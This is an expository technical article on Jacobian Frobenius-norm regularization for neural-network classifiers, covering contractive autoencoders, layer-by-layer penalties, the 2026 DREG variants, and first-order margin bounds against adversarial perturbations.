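# Jacobian Frobenius-norm regularization and its random-projection estimators

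## The Jacobian of a classifier and the penalty on its size

Jacobian regularization trains classifiers, usually neural networks, so that a small change to the input produces only a small change in the output. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. That loss depends on the outputs at those examples and not on how fast the outputs change nearby. An attacker can make the resulting image classifiers give a wrong label with high confidence by altering a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices. To counter this, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, add a term to the loss that grows with the network's sensitivity to its input. Earlier work also penalized sensitivity, and Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves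 Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, trace a close relative of the method back to 1991 and list several independent rediscoveries since.

### From a small change to a matrix

A classifier with I inputs and C classes uses a network f to turn an input vector x into C numbers called logits, one raw score per class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, I is 784 and C is 10.

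The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the C × I matrix of partial derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs. Its entry J_ci = ∂f_c/∂x_i is the rate at which logit c changes when only input i changes, so each row is the gradient of one logit. For the digit classifier, J has 7,840 entries, which generally differ from image to image.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from the first-order expansion of the logits around x. If e is a small perturbation, a vector of changes to the inputs, then

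f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + J(x)e

with an error that shrinks as the square of the size of e. For small enough e, the product Je is in effect the whole change in the logits. If J has large entries, a tiny e can lift one logit past another, and the predicted label flips.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it splits the input space into regions and applies a single linear map plus a constant on each, so the expansion is exact inside a region. It stops being exact once e moves the input into a neighboring region with a different J, and J(x) contains no information about how near that border is.

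### Two ways to measure J

A penalty on the size of J requires a single number for that size, and two norms are relevant here. The Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, and it corresponds to an average over directions. The spectral norm, ‖J‖₂, corresponds to the worst direction. It is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, that is, the maximum of ‖Je‖/‖e‖ over all nonzero e, with both lengths Euclidean.

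The average comes out of a short calculation. Let e be isotropic noise, equally strong in every direction: its entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Logit c then changes by Σ_i J_ci e_i. The square of this sum contains a term J_ci J_ck e_i e_k for every pair of inputs i and k. When i and k differ, the term averages to zero, because the two noise values are independent. When they coincide, it averages to σ²J_ci². Adding up over all inputs and all logits gives

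E‖Je‖² = σ²‖J‖_F²

The mean squared change in the logits is the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) derive this identity for the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, and the same algebra works for logits. The identity is exact for the network's linear approximation, but for the network itself it becomes exact only in the limit as σ goes to zero, which is how Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) state it in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*.

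The noise need not be Gaussian. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same identity with vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. In *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026), Janvier and Meunier train networks to simulate physical systems and prove the identity for any random vector v whose average outer product E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix. This choice also helps later, because the computationally efficient estimator of the penalty uses the same calculation with the random vector on the other side of J.

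The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ describes the worst case, where someone chooses the perturbation e to change the logits as much as possible. To first order, a perturbation of length r moves the logits by at most r‖J‖₂, and at least one direction reaches that limit. For this reason, *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) uses the spectral norm to measure how sensitive a network is to its input.

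Suppose a toy classifier has two inputs, two logits and

J = [[3, 0], [0, 1]]

The Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 1 = 10 and its spectral norm is 3. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each input has variance 0.01, so the mean squared change in the logits is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 changes only the first input and moves the output by 0.3. The squared change is 0.09, which is smaller than the average for the noise because the perturbation is shorter. Its squared length is 0.01, while noise on two inputs has a mean squared length of 0.02. Per unit of squared input length, the squared change in the output is 5 for the noise and 9 for the worst direction.

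How far apart can the two norms be? The answer depends on the rank of J, the number of independent directions in which it responds at all. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the relation, which for a matrix of rank r reads

‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r · ‖J‖₂

The Frobenius and spectral norms of J are equal when J has rank one. J has C rows, so its rank is at most C and its Frobenius norm is at most √C times its spectral norm. That limit is about 3.2 for ten digit classes and about 32 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Ipsen and Saibaba study the ratio ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖₂², called the stable rank, which stays low when a few directions dominate. If each stretch factor of a matrix is half the one before, the stable rank is below 4/3 however large the matrix. In the toy example it is 10/9.

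A small Frobenius norm therefore guarantees a small spectral norm, but the bound is loose. Replacing both diagonal entries of the toy matrix with √5 leaves the squared Frobenius norm at 10 but lowers the spectral norm from 3 to about 2.2. So two networks can have the same penalty but different worst-case sensitivity. Varga and colleagues use the Frobenius norm as a proxy because they consider the spectral norm infeasible to compute or even approximate directly during training. They also warn that penalties within a constant factor of each other can still produce very different models, as L1 and L2 penalties on weights do.

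The number of inputs matters more than this gap between norms. Noise of variance σ² on each of I inputs has a mean squared length of Iσ². To first order, an attacker's perturbation of the same squared length can change the logits by a squared distance of Iσ²‖J‖₂². The noise changes them by a squared distance of σ²‖J‖_F² on average, which is at most Cσ²‖J‖₂². The attacker's squared change is therefore larger by a factor of at least I/C. For the digit classifier this factor is 78, or almost nine in unsquared distance. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation of the same size, so evidence about one kind of robustness is weak evidence about the other.

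### The training loss

The Jacobian penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of J at the training inputs. With θ for the network's parameters and (x, y) for an input and its correct label, training minimizes

L(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖J(x)‖_F² ]

Here ℓ is the classification loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The average is over a batch of training examples. The weight λ sets how much the sensitivity penalty counts relative to the classification loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Computing J exactly requires one backward pass through the network per class, which is slow when there are many classes.

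The second term differs between papers, so their values of λ are not directly comparable. Hoffman and colleagues, who used λ = 0.01 on MNIST, multiply the squared norm by λ/2. Jakubovitz and Giryes, who used λ = 0.1 on MNIST, sum the squared norms over all training examples, take the square root, and multiply by λ. Some researchers also differentiate the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. Varga and colleagues compared the two and preferred logits for training, partly because the softmax can flatten the gradients used for learning. Novak and colleagues, however, found the logit Jacobian less informative than the softmax Jacobian for predicting test performance.

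On its own, the penalty is trivially minimized by a network that outputs the same logits for every input, which has J = 0 everywhere but cannot tell classes apart. Walker and colleagues argue that forcing J to zero makes a piecewise-linear network constant on each region and severely damages its performance. The classification loss therefore has to counteract the penalty, and accuracy will probably fall once λ is large enough.

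A second way to lower the penalty without improving robustness is to shrink the logits. Dividing them all by ten leaves every predicted label and every distance to a decision boundary unchanged, but reduces ‖J‖_F² by a factor of 100. A low Jacobian norm therefore does not prove robustness by itself. The norm has to be judged relative to the logit gap, which is the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. The bounds that connect the penalty to robustness contain this ratio. Cross-entropy discourages the rescaling because shrinking the gap on correctly classified examples raises the loss.

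The penalty is also local: it constrains J only at the training inputs, so a network could in principle be flat at each training point and steep in between. Varga and colleagues raise this objection and report that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, did not find such solutions in their experiments on real and synthetic tasks. These results do not guarantee that a particular network will avoid the problem.

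### Weight decay as the linear case

For a linear model, f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian is the weight matrix W at every input. The penalty is then λ‖W‖_F², a constant times the sum of the squared weights, and it excludes the offsets b. This is ordinary weight decay, also known as L2 regularization, as both Varga and colleagues and Hoffman and colleagues point out.

The Jacobian penalty is the same as weight decay for a single linear layer, but the two differ once the network has a nonlinearity. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights, J(x) = W₂Q(x)W₁, where Q(x) is a diagonal matrix with a one for each hidden unit that is active at x and a zero for each that is not. Weight decay penalizes every weight, while the Jacobian penalty at x depends only on the products of weights along active paths. Multiplying W₂ by ten and dividing W₁ by ten therefore leaves J unchanged but usually changes the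 sum of squared weights. Weight decay still limits sensitivity indirectly, because in a fully connected ReLU network the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is an upper bound on ‖J‖_F.

The Jacobian penalty also differs from a penalty on the gradient of the loss, because it acts on every row of J, while the loss gradient is the single vector Jᵀ(p − y). Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is now a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

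### The vocabulary of robustness

The margin of an example is the distance in input space to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A classifier with large margins is robust to small perturbations. Experimenters can't determine margins directly from a deep network, so they perturb inputs and count errors.

An Lp perturbation is a change to the input whose size, measured in a chosen norm, stays within a limit. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in L∞ and 2.8 in L2, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and limit. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches within the limit for a perturbation that makes the model err. A natural perturbation is one that no attacker chose, such as sensor noise, blur, weather or a different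 source of images. Of these, only sensor noise resembles the isotropic noise in the identity above. Blur and fog change many pixels together by large amounts, so a first-order argument is of little use for them.

Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy on test inputs altered by a stated attack of a stated size. A weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack of that size.

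Adversarial training, the most direct alternative to the Jacobian penalty, trains the model on inputs that an attack has altered, paired with their correct labels. Jakubovitz and Giryes test each method alone and the two combined.

A smaller J should help against small perturbations, but the definitions don't establish how much the penalty improves robust accuracy, or whether the improvement holds under strong attacks as well as random noise. They also don't establish whether it extends to blur, weather and new sources of images, which the theory barely covers, or how much the penalty reduces clean accuracy and increases computing time.

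## Origins in contractive autoencoders and layer-by-layer penalties

The Jacobian penalty on classifiers comes from work on unsupervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabeled inputs. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) added the squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian to the training loss of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder f turns an input x into a vector of hidden values h, the code, and the decoder g turns the code back into an approximation of x. Rifai and colleagues used

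h = s(Wx + b) and g(h) = s(Wᵀh + c)

where W is a weight matrix, b and c are offsets, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, a measure of the difference between x and g(f(x)). A code with fewer entries than the input forces the network to compress. By 2011 researchers often used codes with more entries than the input, and a network of that kind can reconstruct x perfectly without extracting any useful features. It needs some further constraint.

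Reconstruction was only a means. Researchers trained an encoder on unlabeled data, discarded the decoder, put an output layer on top and trained the result as a classifier, so a good code was one that made a good starting point. Rifai and colleagues proposed that such a code should barely move when the input changes slightly. Their contractive autoencoder minimizes

sum over x of [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖_F² ]

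where L is the reconstruction error and J_f is the Jacobian of the encoder, with one row per hidden unit instead of one per class. The reconstruction error keeps the code from collapsing to a constant, as the classification loss does for the logits. The network could also lower the penalty by shrinking the code and letting the decoder scale it up again. The shared weights prevent this, because the decoder uses Wᵀ and shrinks along with the encoder.

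### A closed form for one layer

Hidden unit j has the value h_j = s(z_j), with z_j = Σ_i W_ji x_i + b_j. The derivative of the sigmoid is s(z)(1 − s(z)), so the chain rule gives ∂h_j/∂x_i = h_j(1 − h_j)W_ji. Squaring each entry and adding them all up gives

‖J_f(x)‖_F² = Σ_j (h_j(1 − h_j))² Σ_i W_ji²

The forward pass has already produced every h_j, and the inner sum is the squared length of row j of W, which is the same for every example in a batch. Computing the penalty therefore takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error, and both scale with the number of weights. Computing J_f by backpropagation would take one backward pass per hidden unit, or a thousand passes for the encoders that Rifai and colleagues tested. The shortcut works only for a single layer. With a second layer on top, each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over paths through the first layer, so the penalty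 no longer reduces to one factor per unit times the squared length of a weight row.

Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty, and in a linear encoder this is the only way to lower it. In a sigmoid encoder, pushing the hidden values toward 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, also lowers it. The factor (h(1 − h))² in the formula falls from 0.0625 at h = 0.5 to 0.0023 at h = 0.05. Rifai and colleagues called a unit saturated when its value was below 0.05 or above 0.95. On MNIST, an average of 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were saturated per image, compared with 13% for an autoencoder with weight decay.

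### Reconstruction against contraction

The penalty applies equally to all input directions, but the reconstruction error counteracts it mainly in the directions along which the data vary. Shifting or slanting a handwritten digit, or thickening its strokes, leaves a plausible digit, while most other changes to the image's 784 pixels produce images unlike anything in the data. The plausible images form a thin, curved surface in the input space, called the data manifold. Two neighboring training images on this surface need different codes for the decoder to reconstruct both, so the reconstruction error limits contraction along the manifold. Little limits it in the remaining directions, so the code ends up sensitive mainly to changes along the manifold.

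Rifai and colleagues checked this by computing the singular values of J_f, its stretch factors in different directions, on a gray-scale version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the alternatives, and a steeper decline after them. They also measured the ratio of the distance between codes to the distance between inputs, for pairs of points at increasing separation. For the contractive autoencoder, this ratio was lowest close to the data and rose with distance until saturation reduced it again. The contraction was therefore local rather than a uniform rescaling of the whole space.

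In a classifier with a Jacobian penalty, the classification loss counteracts the penalty's contraction only along directions that help separate the classes.

### Results with contractive pre-training

Rifai and colleagues compared several methods of initializing a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, training the classifier on labeled data after each initialization. The alternatives to the contractive autoencoder included denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones, and the restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model then common for pre-training.

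| Pre-training method | MNIST test error | Average ‖J_f‖_F on MNIST, before training on labels | Gray-scale CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | 1.14% | 0.00007 | 47.86% |
| Denoising autoencoder, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.00009 | 54.81% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 0.00025 | not given |
| Denoising autoencoder, inputs randomly set to zero | 1.57% | 0.00079 | 49.03% |
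| Autoencoder with weight decay | 1.68% | 0.00050 | 55.03% |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.78% | 0.00175 | 55.47% |

On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder misclassifies four fewer of the 10,000 test images than the Gaussian denoising autoencoder. Its lead on the photographs is larger. Rifai and colleagues emphasize that a smaller Jacobian norm went with a lower test error, and the table mostly supports this. But the six methods also differ in other ways, so the correlation is weak evidence that the smaller norm caused the lower error.

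They then trained a second contractive autoencoder on the codes of the first and tested the two-layer stack on seven harder tasks. The stack had the lowest error on four of them. In telling tall rectangles from wide ones, its error rate was 1.21%, against 1.99% for the best three-layer rival. On digits over a background of random noise, it did much worse than stacked Boltzmann machines, with an error rate of 10.90% against 6.73%. These results all measure clean accuracy, so they are evidence that contraction gives useful features but leave open whether the resulting classifiers resist perturbations.

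### Denoising and second derivatives

Denoising autoencoders turn out to carry a Jacobian penalty of their own. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, derive it for Gaussian noise ε of variance σ². Write r(x) = g(f(x)) for the full round trip through encoder and decoder, and ℒ for the loss. Then

ℒ(x + ε) ≈ ℒ(x) + ∇ℒ · ε + ½ εᵀHε

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℒ with respect to the input. The middle term averages to zero. The last averages to σ²/2 times the sum of H's diagonal entries, by the same cancellation that gives the noise identity for J. If ℒ is the squared reconstruction error, that sum equals 2‖J_r(x)‖_F² plus a term that multiplies the remaining reconstruction error by second derivatives of r. The extra term fades as reconstruction improves, so training with a little noise is approximately clean training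 with the penalty σ²‖J_r(x)‖_F².

This penalty applies to J_r, the Jacobian of the full reconstruction (encoder followed by decoder), while the contractive autoencoder penalizes only the encoder's Jacobian. Rifai and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the encoder penalty. First, the classifier uses only the encoder, so it doesn't benefit from robustness in the decoder. Second, J_r is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, so training can lower the penalty on J_r by making the decoder less sensitive to its input, which may hurt reconstruction.

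Both penalties describe the network only very near each training point. In *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011) tried to extend robustness farther from these points by also penalizing the encoder's second derivatives, which determine how fast J_f changes with the input. They computed the Jacobian term exactly and estimated the second-derivative term by random sampling. They report that the resulting codes were significantly better starting points for deep classifiers than those of earlier methods.

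### From codes to classifiers

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to classifiers under attack. They first tried cleaning adversarial digits with an autoencoder before classifying them, which removed at least 90% of the errors the attack had caused. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network, and attacks on this combination needed smaller changes than attacks on the classifier alone. For one network, the average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier itself had to be trained to be insensitive to changes in its input.

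The objective they wrote down adds λ‖∂y/∂x‖_F to the loss of each training example, where y is the network's output. Apart from the missing square, this is the Jacobian penalty. They judged it too expensive to compute with standard backpropagation, an obstacle that random projections later removed, and replaced it with a layer-by-layer penalty,

Σ_l λ_l ‖∂h_l/∂h_(l−1)‖_F

where h_l is the output of layer l and h_0 is the input. Each term involves one layer, so the cheap formula from the contractive autoencoder applies. They named the result the Deep Contractive Network.

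Gu and Rigazio's attack searches for a small perturbation that causes an error, with no upper limit on its size. They tuned it until it fooled the network on at least 99% of images, so only the average distortion it needs measures robustness. They define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the reported values make more sense as the square root of that. If so, a distortion of 0.084 corresponds to an L2 length of about 2.4 for a digit image.

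| MNIST network | Distortion, ordinary training | Distortion, layer-by-layer penalty | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, layer-by-layer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.107 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.102 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Classifier on a 400-unit autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.106 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

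Attacks still succeeded every time, but they needed 27% more distortion against the first network and 8% to 17% more against the other three. The first network also makes over 25% more mistakes on clean digits.

Training with noise produces much of this gain without any penalty. Gu and Rigazio also trained the network with 200 units per layer on inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, which raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095. Adding noise to the hidden layers as well raised it to 0.099. The layer-by-layer penalty raised it to 0.102, with the same 2.0% test error as noise in both the input and hidden layers. Without error bars, this difference of 0.003 is too small to establish that the penalty is better. Combining the penalty with input noise raised the distortion to 0.108, with 2.2% test error. Gu and Rigazio preferred the penalty partly because training with noise takes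 many passes over the data.

### What the layer-by-layer form gives up

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with D layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians,

J = J_D J_(D−1) … J_1

with each factor evaluated at the values that x produces in that layer. The Frobenius norm of a product is at most the product of the Frobenius norms, so

‖J‖_F ≤ ‖J_D‖_F ‖J_(D−1)‖_F … ‖J_1‖_F

Small layer Jacobians are therefore sufficient for a small J, but not necessary, because one layer can amplify a direction that the next one discards. For example, if J_1 = [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and J_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], their product J_2J_1 is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], with a squared norm of 1, while the squared norms of the two layers add up to 102. The full penalty is small for this network, but the layer-by-layer penalty is large, mostly because of the first layer. Even a layer that only copies 100 values to the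 next has a squared norm of 100, although it leaves J unchanged.

So the layer-by-layer penalty excludes some networks that are insensitive as a whole, and these may include the accurate ones. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their penalty limits the network's capacity and called for a study of how much performance is lost compared with the full penalty. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) makes the same point about capacity and adds that test accuracy suffers and that even the layer-by-layer penalty is hard to compute efficiently when layers are wide.

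Hoffman and colleagues also argue that the layer-by-layer penalty constrains capacity more than the full penalty does. They cite Papernot and colleagues (2016) and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) for a loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) for only a marginal gain in robustness. The 2014 paper, however, says only that Gu and Rigazio had taken first steps and that no model yet resisted attacks while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. The algebra supports the claim about capacity, but the size of the accuracy loss is less certain because Hoffman and colleagues' main experiments compare the full penalty with weight decay, dropout and adversarial training, not with the layer-by-layer form. The layer-by-layer form takes less computation and stayed in use for a while. Sokolić and colleagues, who computed the full penalty exactly,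 switched to the layer-by-layer form for a task with many classes.

### DREG, a revival in 2026

Layer-by-layer penalties returned in 2026 under the name DREG, for differential (later derivative) regularization. The version in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) penalizes ‖S_l‖_F² at every layer, where S_l = ∂h_l/∂x is the Jacobian accumulated from the input up to layer l. The last layer's term is the full Jacobian penalty, and the hidden layers add further terms. S_l has one column per input value, so the computation is closer to one forward pass per input value (784 on MNIST) than to the single forward pass that the paper states.

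They also use the product inequality again to bound the network's sensitivity. If the Jacobian of each layer l has a squared norm of at most γ_l, the network stretches distances by at most the product of the √γ_l. Training can enforce that condition only near the training inputs. The bound does not extend to the whole input space because their networks use learned cubic polynomials as activations, and the slopes of these polynomials grow without limit.

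Martnishn and Anderson compared 24 matched pairs of networks on MNIST, with and without DREG. DREG lowered the 99th percentile of the input gradient's size in every pair. In the largest ReLU network, that percentile fell from 3.63 to 1.68, while accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.24%. Spectral normalization, which caps each weight matrix's spectral norm at one, lowered the percentile to 0.66 but reduced accuracy to 95.90%.

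For CIFAR-10, they replaced the final layers of a convolutional network with polynomial layers trained under DREG. Average accuracy over 19 kinds of image corruption rose from 61.5% to 63.8%, with the largest gains on impulse noise, glass blur and Gaussian noise. Under a ten-step gradient attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The new layers changed both the activations and the penalty, so these gains cannot be credited to DREG alone.

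Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, drops the accumulated Jacobian and tests a simpler penalty by itself:

(1/L) Σ_l Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖²

Here L is the number of layers, φ′(z_i) is the slope of the activation function at unit i of layer l, and W_i is the row of weights leading into that unit. With a sigmoid activation, φ′ is h(1 − h), and each layer's term is the contractive autoencoder's closed form. The whole expression is Gu and Rigazio's penalty with the norms squared and the layers weighted equally, although Martnishn cites only the autoencoder paper. With ReLU units, the penalty becomes weight decay applied only to the units active on a given example.

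Martnishn trained 960 small networks, each with two or three hidden layers, covering every combination of four activation functions, six regularization settings, eight datasets and five random seeds. The datasets included digits, heartbeat recordings, reviews and tables of census data. DREG used the same regularization weight throughout, about 0.003. It had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, followed by dropout at 76.55%, spectral normalization at 76.43%, weight decay at 76.37% and no regularization at 76.27%. Across the 32 pairings of activation and dataset, DREG's advantage over no regularization was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its advantages over dropout and spectral normalization were not (p = 0.19 and 0.18). Its advantage over weight decay (p = 0.031) would not be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons.

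Martnishn argues that DREG helps most when data are scarce. Its largest lead, 1.29 percentage points over the average of the other settings, came on 3,500 digits with 40% of the labels corrupted, but it had no lead on 5,600 reviews. The sweep also provides little evidence on robustness to perturbed inputs. Corrupted labels don't test this, and on heartbeat recordings with added Gaussian noise the lead was 0.07 points. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks and warns against extending the results to them. The sweep also omits the full Jacobian penalty, so it doesn't resolve Gu and Rigazio's question about what is lost by using the layer-by-layer shortcut.

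## Theorems linking the Jacobian to margins and generalization

A penalty on J protects a classifier only if a small J goes with a large margin. Several theorems connect the two, and some also relate the margin to accuracy on new data. The simplest is a bound from Jakubovitz and Giryes, which takes a few lines to derive.

### A first-order bound on the margin

Let x be an input that the network correctly assigns to class y, and let k be any other class. The network switches from y to k where the two logits are equal, that is, where g_k = f_y − f_k falls to zero. To first order,

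g_k(x + e) ≈ g_k(x) + (J_y − J_k)e

where J_y and J_k are rows of J(x). The difference g_k falls fastest when e points directly against J_y − J_k, and a step of length d in that direction lowers it by d‖J_y − J_k‖. The linearized boundary between the two classes therefore lies at distance

d_k = g_k(x) / ‖J_y − J_k‖

Jakubovitz and Giryes take this formula from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearizes the boundaries and steps toward the nearest one. The smallest d_k over all wrong classes approximates the margin.

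To bring in the Frobenius norm, note that ‖a − b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖² for any two vectors, because the right side exceeds the left by ‖a + b‖². Both rows belong to J, so ‖J_y‖² + ‖J_k‖² ≤ ‖J‖_F², and hence ‖J_y − J_k‖ ≤ √2‖J‖_F for every k. The numerator g_k is at least the logit gap. To first order, then,

margin ≥ logit gap / (√2‖J‖_F)

With a gap of 4 and a Frobenius norm of 4, the bound is 4/(√2 × 4) ≈ 0.71 in L2. The constant √2 cannot be reduced in general, because the bound is exact when J_k = −J_y and all other rows are zero.

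Jakubovitz and Giryes conclude that the penalty increases the distance an attacker must move an input to change its predicted class. However, a smaller Jacobian norm raises only a lower bound on that distance, so the distance itself could stay the same.

### Converting the bound to other norms

Martnishn and Anderson's attack on CIFAR-10 could change each input value by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives a perturbation of L2 length (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74. This is about two and a half times the example's margin of 0.71, so the bound does not rule out a successful attack. An L2 margin of r guarantees an L∞ margin of only r/√I, where I is the number of inputs. For the example, this is 0.0128, or about 3.3/255. To cover the whole attack, the ratio of gap to norm would have to be 2.46 instead of the example's 1.

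The conversion assumes the worst case. To first order, an L∞ perturbation of size ε lowers g_k by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J_y − J_k. That sum reaches √I‖J_y − J_k‖ only when all the entries are equal in magnitude. If 300 entries are equal in magnitude and the rest are zero, with the same Frobenius norm, the factor is √300 ≈ 17 instead of 55, and the L∞ margin is about three times larger.

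The bound also gives little protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot. A change of A in each of n pixels has L2 length √n|A|, so switching one pixel from black to white on a scale from 0 to 1 has length 1. Jakubovitz and Giryes use this to explain a weaker result against such an attack on MNIST.

### Rows that do not matter

Only two rows of J appear in d_k, but the bound contains the norm of all C rows. Suppose J has ten mutually perpendicular rows of equal length and a Frobenius norm of 4. Each row then has length 1.26, and the difference of any two has length 1.79, so a gap of 4 puts the linearized boundary at a distance of 2.24. The bound gives 0.71, which is too small by a factor of √10. With 1,000 such rows, it would be too small by a factor of 32.

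Using the spectral norm removes this error. J_y − J_k is J multiplied on the left by a vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so ‖J_y − J_k‖ ≤ √2‖J‖₂. In the example, ‖J‖₂ is 1.26 and the resulting bound is 2.24, which equals the exact value.

Another remedy, Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz regularization, penalizes the differences directly by summing ‖J_j − J_k‖² over all pairs of classes. This sum equals C‖J‖_F² − ‖Σ_k J_k‖², so it requires only the same C gradients as the Frobenius penalty, although Jakubovitz and Giryes consider it more computationally demanding because it has C(C − 1)/2 terms, or 45 for ten classes. Subtracting the average logit from every logit makes the rows of J sum to zero without changing the softmax probabilities. A network can therefore lower its Jacobian penalty this way without changing its classification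 loss, and the two penalties then differ only by the factor C.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The extra rows make the bound too cautious, but a bend in the function can make it far too optimistic. Take a network with one input and two logits, g/2 and −g/2, where

g(x) = 4 − x − 39 · max(0, x − 0.1)

At x = 0, the entries of J are −1/2 and 1/2, the Frobenius norm is 0.71, and the bound gives a margin of at least 4. But the slope of g changes from −1 to −40 at x = 0.1, and g reaches zero just below x = 0.2, so the true margin is about a twentieth of that lower bound.

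Jakubovitz and Giryes give some evidence on whether trained networks behave like this. They averaged ‖J‖_F over MNIST images before and after DeepFool pushed the images across a decision boundary.

| Training | Average ‖J‖_F at original images | Average ‖J‖_F at attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
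| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 |

The penalty lowered the norm by 78% at the original images and by 71% at the attacked ones, so most of the reduction held at the boundary. The norm was larger at the boundary than at the original images, by a factor of 1.7 with the penalty and 1.3 without it. Jakubovitz and Giryes don't report the corresponding logit gaps, so some of the reduction could be a change in the scale of the logits.

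### Why the classification loss matters

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers the penalty without moving any decision boundary, and only the classification loss discourages this shrinking. In the example with a gap of 4 and a norm of 4, halving the logits cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves the margin bound at 0.71.

With a single wrong class and a logit gap of g, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−g)). Starting from a gap of 4 and a Jacobian norm of 4, halving the logits raises the cross-entropy from 0.018 to 0.127 and lowers the penalty from 16λ to 4λ, so the total loss falls for any λ above about 0.009. With λ = 0.1, shrinking the logits keeps lowering the total loss until the gap is about 1.2. This reduces the network's probability for the correct class from 98% to 76% without making the network more robust.

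Now write r for the ratio of the gap to the Frobenius norm. The total is

log(1 + e^(−g)) + λg²/r²

At any given gap, a larger r makes the total of the cross-entropy and the penalty smaller. Once the scale of the logits has settled, training can lower this total further only by raising r, which also raises the margin bound, r/√2. However, part of any fall in ‖J‖_F will come from a change in the scale of the logits.

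### The curvature argument

Jakubovitz and Giryes also justify the penalty by the curvature of the decision boundaries. Earlier work had linked positively curved boundaries to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs. Jakubovitz and Giryes approximate the matrix of second derivatives of logit k by J_kᵀJ_k. Under this approximation, the curvature is at most ‖J‖_F²‖x‖², a bound that the penalty would lower.

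The margin bound is a better reason for using the penalty than the approximation, which is hard to defend. In a ReLU network, such as the one trained on MNIST, the second derivatives of every logit are zero wherever they exist, but J_kᵀJ_k is not. The scaling is also wrong, since doubling the logits doubles their second derivatives but quadruples J_kᵀJ_k.

### From margins to errors on new data

Sokolić and colleagues avoid the linear approximation and bound a different quantity, the generalization error. This is the difference between a classifier's error rates on its training examples and on new examples from the same source. Their argument uses a framework that Xu and Mannor developed for learning algorithms in general.

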